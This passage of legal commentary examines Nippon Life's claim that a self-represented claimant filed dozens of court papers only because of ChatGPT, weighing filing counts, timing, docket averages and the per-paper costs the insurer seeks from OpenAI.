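Nippon Life says Dela Torre could not have filed so many papers, so often, "but for" ChatGPT. The number alone does not prove this, because some people filed large numbers of papers long before ChatGPT existed. In *In re McDonald* (1989), the Supreme Court counted 73 filings from one man who had no lawyer. In *In re Green* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., put a prisoner's total at between 600 and 700 complaints.

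Her papers also seem to have been fairly short. The insurer reproduces entry 47 on three pages, and entries 111 and 112 on a combined six. A determined person could write three pages in an evening, and if typing was painful, dictation software was available long before ChatGPT.

Her pace is better evidence for the insurer. McDonald's filings were spread over about 18 years, whereas 27 of hers came between 8 and 30 July 2025. (Product Law Perspective makes the pace look even more extreme by fitting all the listed papers in the second lawsuit into about three weeks from 10 March 2025. They actually span most of a year.)

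Even so, access to a chatbot cannot be the whole explanation. Shah and Levy found that cases brought without lawyers averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Dela Torre's second lawsuit had reached entry 137 after 168 days, nearly six times the mid-2025 average. These counts include papers from the judge and the other side, but the case was still unusual for a time when anyone could use ChatGPT.

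After July, the claimant filed only eight more of the listed papers in seven months, although she presumably still had ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the July burst of filing much easier, but something else determined its timing. The arbitration and her quarrel with Wax Jacobs were both at their height that month.

She would probably have filed fewer papers without ChatGPT, and July 2025 would have looked very different. How many fewer is anyone's guess.

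### The cost of each paper

That guess matters because Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay for the extra work. At $400 an hour, the average of about $3,400 a paper would cover eight and a half hours of a lawyer's time. The average is crude because a lawyer may need days to answer a motion for sanctions but can deal with several requests for judicial notice at once.

The real cost per paper is probably lower, because the total seems to cover other work too. Nippon Life describes it as the cost of defending and enforcing the settlement as well as answering her motions. That would include responding to her complaints in the second lawsuit.

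OpenAI could also argue that it should not pay for papers she would have filed anyway. If she would have filed 30 papers without ChatGPT instead of 88, the other 58 would account for about $198,000 at the average cost. But the 30 would probably have included the motion to reopen and the claims against Nippon Life in the second lawsuit, which were likely among the most expensive to answer, so the other 58 could have cost much less.

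Some of the $300,000 may not have been an extra expense. Wax Jacobs works for Nippon Life, which would presumably have paid his salary whether or not Dela Torre went back to court. The insurer does not say whether the figure includes his time.
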